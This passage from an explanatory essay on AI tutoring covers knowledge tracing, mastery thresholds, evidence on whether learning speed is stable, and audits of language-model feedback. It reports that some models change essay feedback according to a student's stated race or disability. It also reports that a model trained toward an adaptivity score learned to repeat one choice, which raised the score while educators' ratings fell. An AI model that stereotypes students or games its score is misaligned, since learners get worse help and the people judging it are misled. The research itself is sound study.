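With equal numbers of beginners and advanced students, the average is 70.5 if everyone gets high support, 70 if everyone gets low support, and 72.5 if each group gets its better method. The two groups do better with different methods, a pattern called a crossover interaction. Experiments on learning styles found such interactions only about as often as chance would produce them.

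Labeling mistakes also do less harm here than in the learning-style example. A beginner mistaken for advanced loses 5 points, and an advanced student mistaken for a beginner loses 4. Personalizing therefore beats giving everyone high support if the tutor places more than five in nine students correctly, compared with more than five in seven for the picture and audio lessons.

The effect is strongest in higher education and weaker in languages and the humanities. Few studies cover primary schools, where many AI tutor users are. Prior knowledge is a matter of degree, so a tutor can't use two averages to determine exactly when to withdraw support. The averages also don't show that the reversal appeared in every study.

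The results nevertheless provide the evidence Cronbach's successors were looking for, that the best teaching method depends on the learner. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) connected the effect to their research on aptitude and teaching method. In a separate meta-analysis of 8,776 effect sizes, Simonsmeier found a correlation of 0.53 between what students knew before and after learning. That correlation alone wouldn't justify adapting instruction, but prior knowledge also changes which kind of help works better.

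Prior knowledge, unlike a learning style, is supposed to change during the lessons. A student can move from the top row of the table to the bottom row within weeks, so the tutor has to keep checking what the student knows.

### Estimating a skill from answers

The classic way to estimate whether a student has mastered a skill is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Albert Corbett and John Anderson introduced in 1994. It assumes that a student has either mastered a skill or not, and after each answer it updates *L*, the estimated probability that they have. It also uses three other probabilities for each skill. The slip probability *S* is the chance that a student who has mastered the skill answers wrongly. The guess probability *G* is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it answers correctly. The learning probability *T* is the chance that a student who hasn't mastered it learns it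 from one question and its feedback. Developers can estimate *S*, *G* and *T* from earlier students' records, for example with the software that *pyBKT* (2021) describes.

The tutor first revises *L* in light of the answer, giving an interim estimate *E*:

After a correct answer: *E* = *L*(1 − *S*) / [*L*(1 − *S*) + (1 − *L*)*G*]

After a wrong answer: *E* = *LS* / [*LS* + (1 − *L*)(1 − *G*)]

It then allows for what the student may have learned from the question:

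New *L* = *E* + (1 − *E*)*T*

Suppose Lena is starting to add fractions, and the tutor uses a starting probability of 0.30, a slip of 0.10, a guess of 0.20 and a learning probability of 0.15. Of 100 students in her position, 30 have mastered the skill, and 27 of those answer correctly. Of the 70 who have not, 14 guess correctly. If Lena answers correctly, the chance that she has mastered the skill is 27/(27 + 14), or 0.66. She may also have learned the skill from the question, so the tutor adds 15 percent of the remaining 0.34, which brings the estimate to 0.71.

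If Lena answers wrongly, she is one of 59 students, of whom three slipped and 56 didn't know how, so the chance that she has mastered the skill falls to 3/59, or 0.05. Adding 15 percent of the remaining 0.95 raises it to 0.19.

The same steps give these estimates for longer runs of answers:

| Lena's answers | Estimate after each answer |
|---|---|
| Right, right, right | 0.71, 0.93, 0.99 |
| Wrong, right, right, right | 0.19, 0.59, 0.89, 0.98 |
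| Right, wrong | 0.71, 0.35 |
| Right, right, right, wrong | 0.71, 0.93, 0.99, 0.91 |

A wrong answer halves the tutor's estimate of a student's skill after only one right answer, but barely changes it after three. Three right answers are also enough for the estimate to recover from an early mistake.

Right answers can also correct a bad starting guess. If the tutor had started Lena at 0.10, perhaps because of a note that she is not good with numbers, three right answers would still take her to 0.96. This works only if the tutor gives her fraction problems.

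Bayesian knowledge tracing is simple enough for a teacher to check by hand, but its predictions can be poor. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (Meng, Zhang and Lin, 2026) compared six methods on four public sets of student records. It used a score called AUC, which measures how often a method gives a higher probability to an answer that turned out right than to one that turned out wrong. Random guessing scores 0.5. Bayesian knowledge tracing scored between 0.51 and 0.57, while deep knowledge tracing, which feeds a student's whole history of answers into a neural network, scored between 0.63 and 0.77.

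### When to move on

A tutor usually lets a student stop practicing a skill once its estimate of the student's mastery reaches a set value, called the *mastery threshold*. The standard threshold, 0.95, also comes from Corbett and Anderson. In the example, two right answers bring Lena to 0.93, and a third takes her past the threshold.

The same threshold can be lenient in one system and strict in another. Bayesian knowledge tracing estimates the probability that a student has mastered the skill, while neural networks estimate the probability that the next answer will be right. In the example, even a student who has certainly mastered the skill answers correctly only 90 percent of the time, so a threshold of 0.95 for the next answer would keep that student practicing forever.

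In records from American middle-school math, Meng and colleagues found that students advanced in 89 percent of cases under Bayesian knowledge tracing and 11 percent under deep knowledge tracing, with the same threshold of 0.80. A company that replaced its old estimator with a more accurate neural network but kept the threshold could unintentionally hold back most of its students.

A threshold that is too low lets students move on with gaps, while one that is too high causes *overpractice*, which *Simulating Learners' Task-Selection Strategies and System Constraints in Mastery Learning* (2026) defines as continued practice of skills a student has already mastered. Overpractice often happens because one problem requires several skills. For example, a student who only needs to practice finding common denominators may also have to simplify every answer. *Optimizing Mastery Learning by Fast-Forwarding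 Over-Practice Steps* (2025) proposes that the tutor complete the steps a student has already mastered.

Strict thresholds hold back students with weak earlier records more often than students with strong ones. In the comparison by Meng and colleagues, students with strong records advanced up to 3.26 times as often, and raising the threshold did not reliably narrow the gap in later performance. These results came from replaying old records, so they show who would have advanced but not what the others would have gained from more practice. In a randomized study of ALEKS, a commercial adaptive learning program, a stricter rule modestly improved how much students remembered, though the effect varied by subject and student.

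### Estimating skill from conversation

In a chat there are often no marked questions. A student may write "so I make them both sixths?", and the tutor has to decide which skill that shows and whether it is right. In *Exploring Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues using LLMs*, Scarlatos, Baker and Lan (2024) had a language model name the skills involved in each turn and judge whether the student's reply was correct. They checked its judgments against those of human experts, then applied knowledge tracing to the results.

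Huang, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Difficulty-Aware Knowledge Tracing in Tutor-Student Dialogues*, added the difficulty of the tutor's next question. They prompt a language model to rate the student's ability in one word, and take the difference between the scores the model assigns to "good" and "bad" as its next word. This gives the ability, θ. They get the difficulty, *d*, in the same way from "hard" and "easy". The chance of a correct reply is then

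1 / (1 + e^(−α(θ − *d*)))

where α is a number, learned from data, that controls how much the gap between ability and difficulty matters. If α is 1, a student with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. So a wrong answer to a hard question need not mean that the student has gone backward.

On real tutoring chats from Eedi, a math platform, this method correctly predicted 64 percent of the time whether the student's next reply would be right, compared with 62 percent for the best method that used only the sequence of right and wrong replies. Huang and colleagues used a small model from 2024, so a current one might do better. Still, conversations give a tutor less evidence of skill than marked exercises do. A student who says "oh, right" may have understood or may just be polite, and a correct reply may only repeat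 the tutor's last hint.

Asking a language model directly what a student knows is less reliable than using a dedicated tracker. In *Problems With Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a widely used language model with a deep knowledge tracing model on a large public set of student records. The tracing model scored an AUC of 0.83, and the language model was still about 6 percent behind after nearly 198 hours of extra training on the task. The language model made more of its errors early in a student's history, when a tutor has the least evidence to correct them, and some of its estimates moved in the wrong direction.

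Newer models still often get this wrong. The LongTutor test gives a system 199 records of a student's past work and a current question, and one of its tasks is to diagnose which of four states of knowledge the student is in. *RegulaTutor* (2026) describes the version with 1,000 cases. The most accurate model compared in *OmniEdu* (September 2026) was trained specifically for education and got 54 percent of the diagnoses right.

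### What adaptation achieves

Software that adapts to skill already had a good record before language models. The reviews that *Learning Context Matters* cites found consistent gains from these older programs, known as intelligent tutoring systems, though the gains were smaller than Bloom's estimate. A 2024 review of tutoring found that gains tend to shrink when programs grow and researchers use standardized tests. Many students also didn't want to use the older systems, according to The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026).

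These results compare whole programs with other kinds of teaching. A program that adapts also gives instant feedback and plenty of practice, so its success doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed. To find that out, researchers have to give two groups the same tutor and make it adapt for only one of them.

Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, tested adapting to demonstrated skill in a five-month Python course at ten high schools in Taipei. All 770 students in the analysis had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which held back answers until a student had made a real effort. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to a fixed series of practice problems, ordered from easy to hard. For the others, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem.

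The algorithm estimated three things about each student in each module: how well they started, how well they could do after all the problems, and how much each solved problem improved their performance. It updated these estimates from the student's work. A language model estimated how many serious attempts the student had needed and rated the student's conversation with the chatbot, so that asking what a line of code does counted for more than asking for the answer. The algorithm then simulated many possible series of problems and gave the student the first problem in the best series.

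Students with the adaptive series scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on a final written exam, which everyone took without devices (95 percent confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.28). *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) cites a review of 747 randomized trials in education with a median effect of 0.10, so 0.15 is respectable, especially as both groups already had a chatbot. The study equates the gain with six to nine months of schooling, but Chung told The Hechinger Report that this conversion was "not a perfect estimate".

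Beginners scored 0.215 higher with the adaptive series, while students who already knew some Python scored only 0.008 higher. Because the series did not harm the experienced students, a school could give it to everyone without first sorting them by experience.

It is less clear why the adaptive series worked. Both groups completed about the same number of problems, but students with the adaptive series spent about three minutes longer on each. Chung and colleagues estimate that this extra effort accounts for nearly all of the gain. They attribute it to well-chosen problems, which keep students working because they are neither boring nor hopelessly hard. But anything else that persuaded students to practice longer might have worked as well. The adaptive series was also harder on average. The researchers doubt that this explains the gain, because harder problems in a pilot study helped only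 students who already knew some Python. However, that analysis covered just 28 students.

The trial also doesn't completely isolate demonstrated skill. The algorithm used a pre-course survey and any work from earlier modules to make its first estimate for each student, then corrected that estimate using the student's answers.

Other recent trials are larger or more striking but provide less evidence about adaptation. *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,383 students on questions modeled on the GRE, an admissions exam for graduate schools. Some students spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, some spent an hour with an expert human tutor, and the rest watched unrelated videos. Both kinds of tutor received the student's mistakes from a first test. Students with AI tutors improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos (confidence interval 4.08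 to 8.21), and by about as much as those with human tutors. The match with human tutors was statistically clear for math questions but not for verbal ones.

All the tutors knew their students' mistakes, so the 6 points may come from an hour of good general teaching. Even ordinary chatbots can help that much. Contractor and Reyes gave some undergraduates access to AI tools while they studied an unfamiliar topic, and those students scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterward and 0.21 higher a week later. Across 14 other studies of AI and learning, the average gain was 0.19. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports gains on proctored exams in a trial with 7,200 students, but the instructors designed whatever AI tools they thought would help.

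The Khan Academy experiments are closer to the Taipei design, since both groups had the same tutor and it received the student's record on prerequisite skills in only one of them. The small gain was on the next answer, a much more limited test of learning than an exam after five months, but it was in the same direction.

### When the estimate is wrong

A student's answer is evidence about every skill the question requires. Suppose a fractions question includes the sentence "Maya ate a third of what remained after her brother had eaten half the pizza." If Lena is still learning English, she may get the question wrong because she misunderstands "what remained", and the tutor will lower its estimate of her skill with fractions.

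Knowledge tracing can represent this as a higher chance of slipping. If Lena misreads half of all word problems, her slip probability is 0.50, and a wrong answer should move her estimate from 0.30 to 0.33. With the standard slip probability of 0.10, the estimate falls to 0.19. After several word problems, the tutor could then be confident that she can't add fractions when it has mostly measured her reading. Asking her to work out 1/2 + 1/3 without a story would quickly show whether she can.

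The researchers in Taipei had the same problem with code. Students rarely solved an exercise on the first try, often because they made syntax errors (mistakes in the language's punctuation or spelling) rather than because they misunderstood the task. Ordinary Bayesian knowledge tracing, which uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, would have estimated that they never mastered anything, so the team used a language model to examine what students changed between attempts.

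The list of skills can also be too coarse. If a tutor records all work with fractions as one skill, Lena's good results in shading parts of a circle will hide her trouble with common denominators. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) point out that a list like this produces estimates that agree with each other but are still wrong for teaching.

Estimates also go out of date. *Knowledge Tracing* (2022) notes that the standard Bayesian model leaves out forgetting, so it treats a learned skill as permanent. If Lena reaches 0.99 in June, the tutor will still show 0.99 in September. But students can forget quickly, and in the experiment by Contractor and Reyes, those without AI fell from 57 to 50 percent correct in a week. Newer versions of the model, including the one in *StanBKT* (2026), add a probability of forgetting. A tutor can also ask a review question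 before relying on an old estimate.

The tutor can correct all of these errors by asking another question, but it has to be the right one. More word problems would only reinforce its mistake about Lena.

### Whether language models use the estimate

A tutor can have an accurate record of a student and still teach everyone the same way. Borchers and Shou (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, tested this with 75 moments from real algebra tutoring. They gave three models from 2024 the full context, then removed one part at a time, such as the student's errors or the skills the step required, and measured whether the advice changed. Only one of 15 comparisons showed a clear change, when they removed the errors from one model's prompt. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be chance.

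More recent models do respond to information about the student, though not always to the right information. *Learning Context Matters* had GPT-5.2 choose five teaching strategies from a list of 22 for each of 50 invented calculus students. The model chose once with only the learning goal and once with a profile of the student's motivation and study habits. For every student, the profile moved the model's choices closer to those of two expert instructors, but the instructors still adapted more.

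The researchers then removed one fact at a time from a profile that mixed useful facts with irrelevant ones. Each fact's effect on the model's choices was almost unrelated to how much the experts thought it should matter (correlation 0.11). An interest in crossword puzzles substantially influenced the choices, while some study habits that the experts considered important had little effect. So a tutor that receives a student's full history may act on the wrong part of it.

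The experts are an imperfect standard, because on average they agreed with each other on only about two of the five strategies. The profiles also contained no record of skill, and models may handle "missed four of five questions on equivalent fractions" better than "sometimes gets anxious in exams". *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing* (2026) provides a test closer to skill by comparing a teacher's feedback with that of six models. The teacher changed the amount of five kinds of comment between one draft and the next, while the best model changed three kinds and some changed none. The teacher also treated stronger and weaker writers differently, most visibly by praising the stronger ones more, and varying feedback in this way doesn't necessarily improve it.

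Training a model to adapt more can lower educators' ratings of it. In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) created a score for how well each choice in a series of five activities suited a described student. They took the cases in which a leading AI tutor had scored worst and trained another model to do better on them. The score rose from 0.05 to 0.42, but the average rating from 31 trained educators, who didn't know which version they were seeing, fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

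The model had learned to repeat the best single choice in all five activities. The score did not account for what the student learned between activities, so close guidance that a beginner needed in the first activity also earned full marks in the fifth. A good teacher would have withdrawn that guidance by then, because the student would have learned from the first four.

Most research on language-model tutors doesn't test the whole process, from estimating a student's state to improving their learning. Adak and colleagues examined 88 studies. Twenty explicitly estimated the student's state, and 14 of those used the estimate to choose what to do. Only nine of the 14 also had an explicit teaching method and measured a result.

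In the Taipei tutor, the language model judged the student's attempts and held the conversation, while a separate algorithm kept the estimate and chose the next problem. The gain therefore didn't depend on whether the chatbot would adapt when given the student's record.

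## Whether learning speed is a stable trait

The algorithm in the Taipei trial measured learning speed in one way, by estimating how much each solved problem improved a student's performance. Any tutor that tracks students' skills collects the data for such an estimate, so "fast learner" may be the easiest trait to infer from a student's work. Suppose Sam reaches 80 percent accuracy on adding fractions after about four problems and Lena after 13. A tutor could label Sam a fast learner and Lena a slow one, then plan harder topics for Sam and fewer topics for Lena. That would make sense only if Lena gains less than Sam from each problem and would do so in the next topic too.

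Experts have long disagreed about whether some students learn faster than others. Bloom wrote that most students learn at very similar rates when conditions are favorable, while a National Academy of Sciences report stated that high-ability learners learn faster. Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) wrote that neither source gave evidence, and they set out to test both claims in *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*. They expected to find differences and, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner*, hoped to identify fast learners and study how those students learned.

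### A starting level and a slope

Their model gives each student a starting level and a learning rate. It works in log odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. A 50 percent chance is 0 in log odds, 80 percent is 1.39 and 95 percent is 2.94. On this scale the model treats practice as a straight line:

log odds of a right answer = (*a* + *a*<sub>student</sub> + *a*<sub>skill</sub>) + (*b* + *b*<sub>student</sub> + *b*<sub>skill</sub>) × *n*

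Here *n* is the number of times the student has already practiced the skill. The first bracket is the starting level, which is the sum of the average (*a*), an adjustment for the student and an adjustment for the skill. The second bracket is the slope, or learning rate, and has the same three parts. If students differ in speed, *b*<sub>student</sub> will vary a lot between students.

Suppose Lena starts at 55 percent and Sam at 75 percent, and both gain 0.09 in log odds per attempt, the typical rate in the 2023 data. Lena starts at 0.20 and needs 13 attempts to reach 1.39. Sam starts at 1.10 and needs between three and four. A tutor that counted attempts would classify Lena as the slower learner, although she and Sam improve at the same rate.

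### What 1.3 million attempts showed

Koedinger and colleagues fitted the model to 27 datasets with 1.3 million attempts by almost 7,000 students. The courses covered math, science and languages from late elementary school to college, and the students practiced with tutoring software, online courses or educational games. The typical student began at about 65 percent accuracy, even after lectures or reading, and needed about seven attempts to reach 80 percent.

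To see how much students varied, the researchers compared those at the 25th percentile, who are ahead of a quarter of the students, with those at the 75th, who are ahead of three quarters. The table gives the attempts each needed to reach 80 percent:

| Students compared by | 25th percentile | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Starting knowledge | 13.1 | 3.7 |
| Learning rate | 7.9 | 6.9 |

A student who starts at a low level needs about nine more attempts than one who starts at a high level, while a slower learner needs only one more than a faster learner. Koedinger and colleagues attribute the differences in starting level mostly to earlier experience, such as talking about fractions with a parent while making pancakes.

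A model can also find similar learning rates because it is bad at detecting different ones. The researchers therefore tested it on simulated students whose rates varied, and it detected the variation. It also found that learning rates varied about seven times as widely across skills as across students. So the model can detect differences in speed, at least when they are large.

Students did not all learn at the same rate, though. Giving each one a separate learning rate improved the model in 21 of the 27 datasets on one statistical criterion, and in 15 on a stricter one. Rates varied more in the language courses than in math or science.

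The result applies to practice with software that gave immediate feedback, explained on request, usually made students reach or see the right answer before going on, and offered varied tasks on each skill. A student who gets vague explanations from a chatbot and few problems isn't practicing under those conditions. The learning rate also measures gain per attempt, not per hour, so a student who takes four minutes per problem can have the same rate as one who takes one minute and still finish the unit much later.

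Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same pattern in *Replicating an "Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate"* (2024). They used about 820,000 observations of more than 15,000 students on six geometry topics in MATHia, a commercial math tutor made by Carnegie Learning, where they work. Starting levels again varied widely and learning rates much less. Rates varied most in a topic on parallelograms, where the middle half of students spanned a range of 0.12 log odds per attempt. That is several times the typical spread in the 2023 study, but the average student in that topic gained 0.45 per attempt, so slower students were still improving quickly. The researchers also warn that the model estimated the average starting level poorly, and they caution against accepting its estimates without qualification yet.

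The newest replication tests exercises written by a language model. In *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, Beauchesne, Maroti and colleagues (2026) analyzed 366,127 attempts by 7,161 users of Campus AI, an app that turns students' own course materials into practice questions. Users at the 25th and 75th percentiles of starting knowledge needed 12.2 and 2.8 attempts to reach 80 percent, while those at the same percentiles of learning rate needed 8.3 and 7.0. The researchers also work for the company that makes the software. They had only about 51 attempts per user on average, and a median of three skills. When a statistical model has little data on a student, it pulls that student's estimate toward the average, which makes students look more alike.

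In *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, Koedinger, Blaser and colleagues (2025) tested a label that teachers often use, "weak at math", on community college chemistry students. They followed the students through a semester of online practice, with more than 612,000 interactions in total. Students with weaker math preparation started lower on the more mathematical chemistry topics, but they improved at nearly the same rate as the others. The software gave math hints when students needed them, which probably helped. A tutor that slowed the chemistry course for these students because of their math record would have treated weaker preparation as slower learning.

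### What the starting level may hide

Justin Skycak, who has taught advanced math to children and works on a math-learning system, thinks the model counts fast learning as prior knowledge (*Critique of Paper*). In the 2023 data, students had usually attended a lecture or read a text before their first practice problem, so a student who understood the lecture at once and one who had met the topic before would both start practice at a high level. Sam may have learned a great deal in the ten minutes before practice began, and the model would record none of it as learning.

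The data can't settle this, because nobody measured the students before the lecture. So the study shows, at most, that students gain similar amounts from each practice problem with feedback. It can't show that they gain similar amounts from an explanation, and explaining is much of what an AI tutor does.

Skycak also disputes that the rates are similar. An attempt raised accuracy by 2.56 points for the student at the 75th percentile and by 1.70 points for the student at the 25th, a ratio of 1.5. The counts of attempts, 7.9 and 6.9, give a ratio of only about 1.1. Both comparisons come from the same table, but each figure is a separate median over the 27 datasets, so the ratios don't have to agree. The count of attempts is more useful to a tutor that has to decide how much practice to give.

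Skycak's strongest example is a boy he tutored for an hour a week. The boy did about 400 problems to prepare for the advanced calculus exam and got the top score of 5, while Skycak's school class did about 4,000 problems and averaged 3.6. But the boy had already spent three years talking about math with Skycak every weekend, so he did not start at the same level as the class, and one exceptional student is weak evidence about the middle half of students. Skycak's essay *Student Bite Size vs Curriculum Portion Size* cites broader evidence, including studies from 1988, 2018 and 2019 that found some people learn faster and forget more slowly.

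### The first ten attempts

A more serious challenge comes from a reanalysis of the 2023 data. In *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate*, Lee, Klotz and colleagues (2026) obtained 26 of the 27 datasets and closely reproduced the published results. They then tested whether the results held when the model used only part of the data.

In most datasets the typical student made fewer than ten attempts at a skill, but a few made dozens or hundreds. In one college course, 16 percent of the practice sequences contained 80 percent of the observations, so the long sequences largely determined the result. Lee and colleagues cut every sequence off after its tenth attempt and refitted the same model to the 20 datasets where this was possible. The spread in starting knowledge fell by a median of 1.5 percent, while the spread in learning rates rose by a median of 118 percent, with increases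 in 18 of the 20 datasets.

They also split each of nine datasets into sequences of up to ten attempts and longer sequences, and fitted the model to each part. In all nine, the learning rates were more spread out in the short sequences, by a median of 233 percent. In one high school geometry course, the spread was about seven times as large in the short sequences as in the long ones.

One likely reason is that practice curves flatten. If two students both go from 50 to 95 percent accuracy and then stop improving, one after 10 attempts and the other after 20, the quicker student's log odds rise twice as fast over the first 10 attempts. But a straight line fitted to each student's first 100 attempts is almost flat, so the difference in their slopes nearly disappears. The quicker student's line is even slightly flatter, because more of that record comes after the learning stopped.

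Mastery thresholds add another distortion because they determine how much data each student contributes. Students who learn a skill quickly leave after a few attempts, while those who struggle make many more. Later attempts come increasingly from struggling students, so the average learning curve can look flat even when every student is learning. The same thing happens within one student's record. The model makes a single adjustment to Sam's learning rate for all his skills. If he masters nine skills in three attempts each and needs 40 for the tenth, most of the evidence about his speed comes from the skill he found hard.

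The Campus AI data avoid part of this problem because the app chose exercises largely without regard to performance. But users decided when to stop, and the analysis included sequences of up to 30 attempts. Before Lee's result appeared, Simpson and colleagues predicted something similar, that students' rates would differ more in parts of MATHia where everyone gets the same number of attempts.

Lee and colleagues conclude that the published estimate depends on which attempts are included, and that whether students learn at very different speeds remains an open question. A fit to the first ten attempts is not necessarily more accurate, and with so few answers per skill, it may be hard to tell a fast learning rate from a high starting level.

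They also don't convert the new spread into attempts, but their medians allow a rough calculation. Starting from 65 percent, a student at the 25th percentile of learning rate would need about eight attempts to reach 80 percent, and a student at the 75th percentile about five. The 2023 study reported eight and seven, so speed would matter more than that study suggests, though still less than starting knowledge.

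### When one average rate stops practice too soon

The best argument for inferring learning speed is that tutors already assume a speed for each student. Bayesian knowledge tracing normally gives every student the same learning probability for a skill, an average over earlier students. If students learn at different speeds, this average is too high for the slower ones, so the tutor overestimates how much they have learned.

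Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, used simulated students to measure the harm of fitting one model to slow and fast learners together. None had the skill at the start. Slow learners had a 5 percent chance of learning it on each attempt and needed 20 attempts on average, while fast learners had a 30 percent chance and needed about three. The model fitted to the mixed group had a learning probability of about 10 percent. Doroudi and Brunskill used it to decide when each student could stop, with the usual mastery threshold of 0.95.

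If a student answers the first four questions correctly, the average model estimates a 0.97 chance that they have the skill, so they can stop. A model with the right values for slow learners estimates only 0.84, so 16 of every 100 slow learners with that record would move on without the skill.

The table shows results for 5,000 simulated students of each kind. "Extra attempts" are those a student made after learning the skill.

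| Rule for stopping | Slow learners left without the skill | Fast learners left without the skill | Extra attempts, slow | Extra attempts, fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One average rate | 5.5% | 0.3% | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| The correct rate for each group | 3.0% | 2.0% | 5.6 | 3.3 |
| Three right answers in a row | 10.3% | 0.9% | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Five right answers in a row | 0.4% | 0.02% | 9.9 | 9.8 |

When the tutor used an average learning rate for everyone, slow learners were about 18 times as likely as fast learners to move on too soon. Using an average rate is still far better than giving everyone the same number of questions, which would take about 46 extra attempts per student to make the gap as small. But gaps like these can add up when later topics depend on earlier ones.

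Knowing each student's true speed almost closed the gap, which supports inferring it. However, requiring five right answers in a row left fewer students behind in both groups and needed no labels. But it gave students more practice than they needed, about four extra attempts for slow learners and six or seven for fast ones. In this simulation, the main benefit of knowing a student's speed was saving time.

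The simulated labels were also always correct, and the two simulated groups differed much more than real students seem to. One group learned six times as fast as the other, while Koedinger and colleagues found that the middle half of students differed by about one attempt in eight. The two models define speed differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a tutor that used one average rate would probably harm most real students less than it harmed the simulated ones. The students most at risk are the slowest few percent, who are left out of a comparison between the 25th and 75th percentiles.

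Labeling students as slow or fast learners stopped helping when Doroudi and Brunskill changed how their simulated students learned. The students now improved gradually, as in Koedinger's model, but the tutor's model still treated each skill as either learned or not. With one model for everyone, slow learners had a 49 percent chance of getting the next question right when the tutor stopped the practice, and fast learners had a 60 percent chance. With separate models for the two groups, the chances fell to 45 and 56 percent, so the gap stayed the same.

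The method that worked estimated each student's starting level and slope from their answers as they practiced. The tutor continued until the estimated chance of a right answer had stayed above 95 percent for three attempts, and both groups finished at about 96 percent. With the original all-or-nothing learners, almost everyone learned the skill using this method, but the slow learners made about 19 extra attempts.

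In real classrooms, practice can end early for reasons other than a badly chosen learning rate. Israni, Pane and Sales (2018), in *Mastery Learning in Practice*, studied records from a large trial of an algebra tutor and found that students often moved on without showing mastery. Some moved on because their teachers reassigned them, and reassignment appeared to lower their scores on the final test, though the effect varied a lot between classrooms. Even a perfect estimate of Lena's speed won't help her if she leaves the unit after six problems to keep up with the class.

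### What a tutor should do about speed

If students learn at nearly the same rate, a speed label has no use. Lena needs about nine more problems than Sam because she started lower, so the tutor should give her those problems and then move her to the same next topic. Labeling her slow would also be wrong and harmful, because a tutor that took her 13 attempts as a sign of slow learning might expect her to need 13 in every topic, including ones where she starts ahead.

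Even if students do learn at different speeds, the tutor doesn't have to decide who is slow before it starts. A rule that continues practice until a student's answers show mastery automatically gives slower learners more problems. Such a rule can stop too early, as the simulation shows. A stricter threshold reduces that risk for everyone, but it gives fast learners practice they don't need. A review question a week later can catch students the rule missed.

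A running estimate of the student's learning speed could save them some of that time. The safest version covers one skill, comes only from the student's answers on that skill and is used only to decide when practice stops. Like any other estimate of demonstrated skill, it can then change after a few more answers. An estimate that is too low causes overpractice, which could mean the student covers fewer topics over a year. One that is too high is usually worse, because the student stops practicing before learning the skill.

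A tutor needs evidence that learning speed is stable before applying an estimate from one topic to the next. Differences in students' learning rates aren't enough to show this, because the same students would also have to be fast when tested on something new. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* (2025) reports this kind of test for movement sequences that people learn without being aware of it. Across four experiments with repeated testing, nobody was consistently better at learning, although the same people did differ reliably in working memory and processing speed. School subjects rely much more on working memory and deliberate reasoning, so the result may not apply to fractions.

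A tutoring company could run the equivalent test on its own users. It would estimate each student's learning rate from one set of topics, capping the number of attempts so that every estimate covers the same stretch of practice, and check whether the estimate predicts the student's rate in later topics after controlling for starting level. If it does, the company would still need to run a randomized trial, as it would for a personality profile, this time giving extra problems to a random group of students. The estimate would be worth keeping only if the predicted slow learners gained more from those problems than the predicted fast learners did.

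## What language-model tutors do when they are told or guess a student's identity

A tutor can at least estimate learning speed from a student's own answers, but nothing in Lena's work on fractions shows whether she is an immigrant or comes from a poor family. A language model may still learn this from a school record or guess it from her name and spelling. Researchers test how models use such information by giving them the same student work several times and changing only the description of the student.

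### The paired audit

In a *paired audit*, researchers send a system the same work with different descriptions of the student and compare the replies. Comparing the help that real students receive doesn't settle whether a tutor responds to their identity, because the students also hand in different work. If a tutor gives boys more comments about evidence than it gives girls, the boys may have used less evidence.

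The method comes from research on hiring. Economists sent employers résumés that differed only in the name, and those with White-sounding names got more calls than those with Black-sounding names, as *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a tutor treats English learners differently. They collect a few hundred pieces of student work, such as Lena's sum, and write two prompts that are identical except that one adds a sentence saying the student is learning English. The prompt without that sentence shows what the tutor does by default. The auditor sends each piece of work with each prompt, in separate conversations so that the tutor never sees both versions. They score every reply in the same way, for example by its reading level or by whether it points out the mistake. They then subtract one score from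 the other for each piece of work and check whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce.

The last step matters because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time. One harsh reply and one kind reply could differ by chance, but a few hundred pairs can show a pattern. The audit can then establish that the description changed the replies. It can't establish which reply would teach the student more, because it doesn't test the replies on students.

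### Feedback on identical essays

*Marked Pedagogies* (Tan, Phalen and Demszky, 2026) audited the feedback that four language models gave on 600 persuasive essays by American eighth graders. Half of the essays were about whether a school should require community service, and half argued that a face-shaped landform on Mars is natural. The models (GPT-4o, GPT-3.5-turbo and two versions of Meta's Llama) took the role of a middle school English teacher and commented on passages in each essay. The basic prompt asked for feedback suited to the student's needs. Other versions added a sentence about the student, for example that they were Black, White, female or unmotivated, or had a learning disability.

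The researchers then looked for words that were more common in feedback written with one description than with its opposite. For English learners and students with learning disabilities, they compared the feedback with feedback written without a description. They picked the 20 most distinctive words for each description and calculated what share of the feedback those words made up, leaving out very common words and words about the essay topics.

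| Description of the student | Some of the distinctive words | Share with no description | Share with this description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | powerful, experience, systemic | 1.0% | 2.9% |
| Hispanic | family, cultural, English | 1.7% | 3.7% |
| Asian | respect, culture, academic | 2.4% | 3.9% |
| Female | love, empathy, feel | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| English learner | spelling, verb, tense | 4.9% | 8.7% |
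| Learning disability | great, easier, simpler | 3.3% | 6.6% |
| Unmotivated | let's, interesting, love | 5.8% | 10.1% |
| Low-achieving | should, error, unclear | 10.6% | 13.0% |

When the prompt described the student as Black, the models praised personal stories and encouraged the student to write about leadership and history. When it described the student as Hispanic, they often corrected the student's English, much as they did for English learners, although the prompt contained no information about language. When it described the student as White, they commented more on claims and evidence and more often discouraged writing in the first person.

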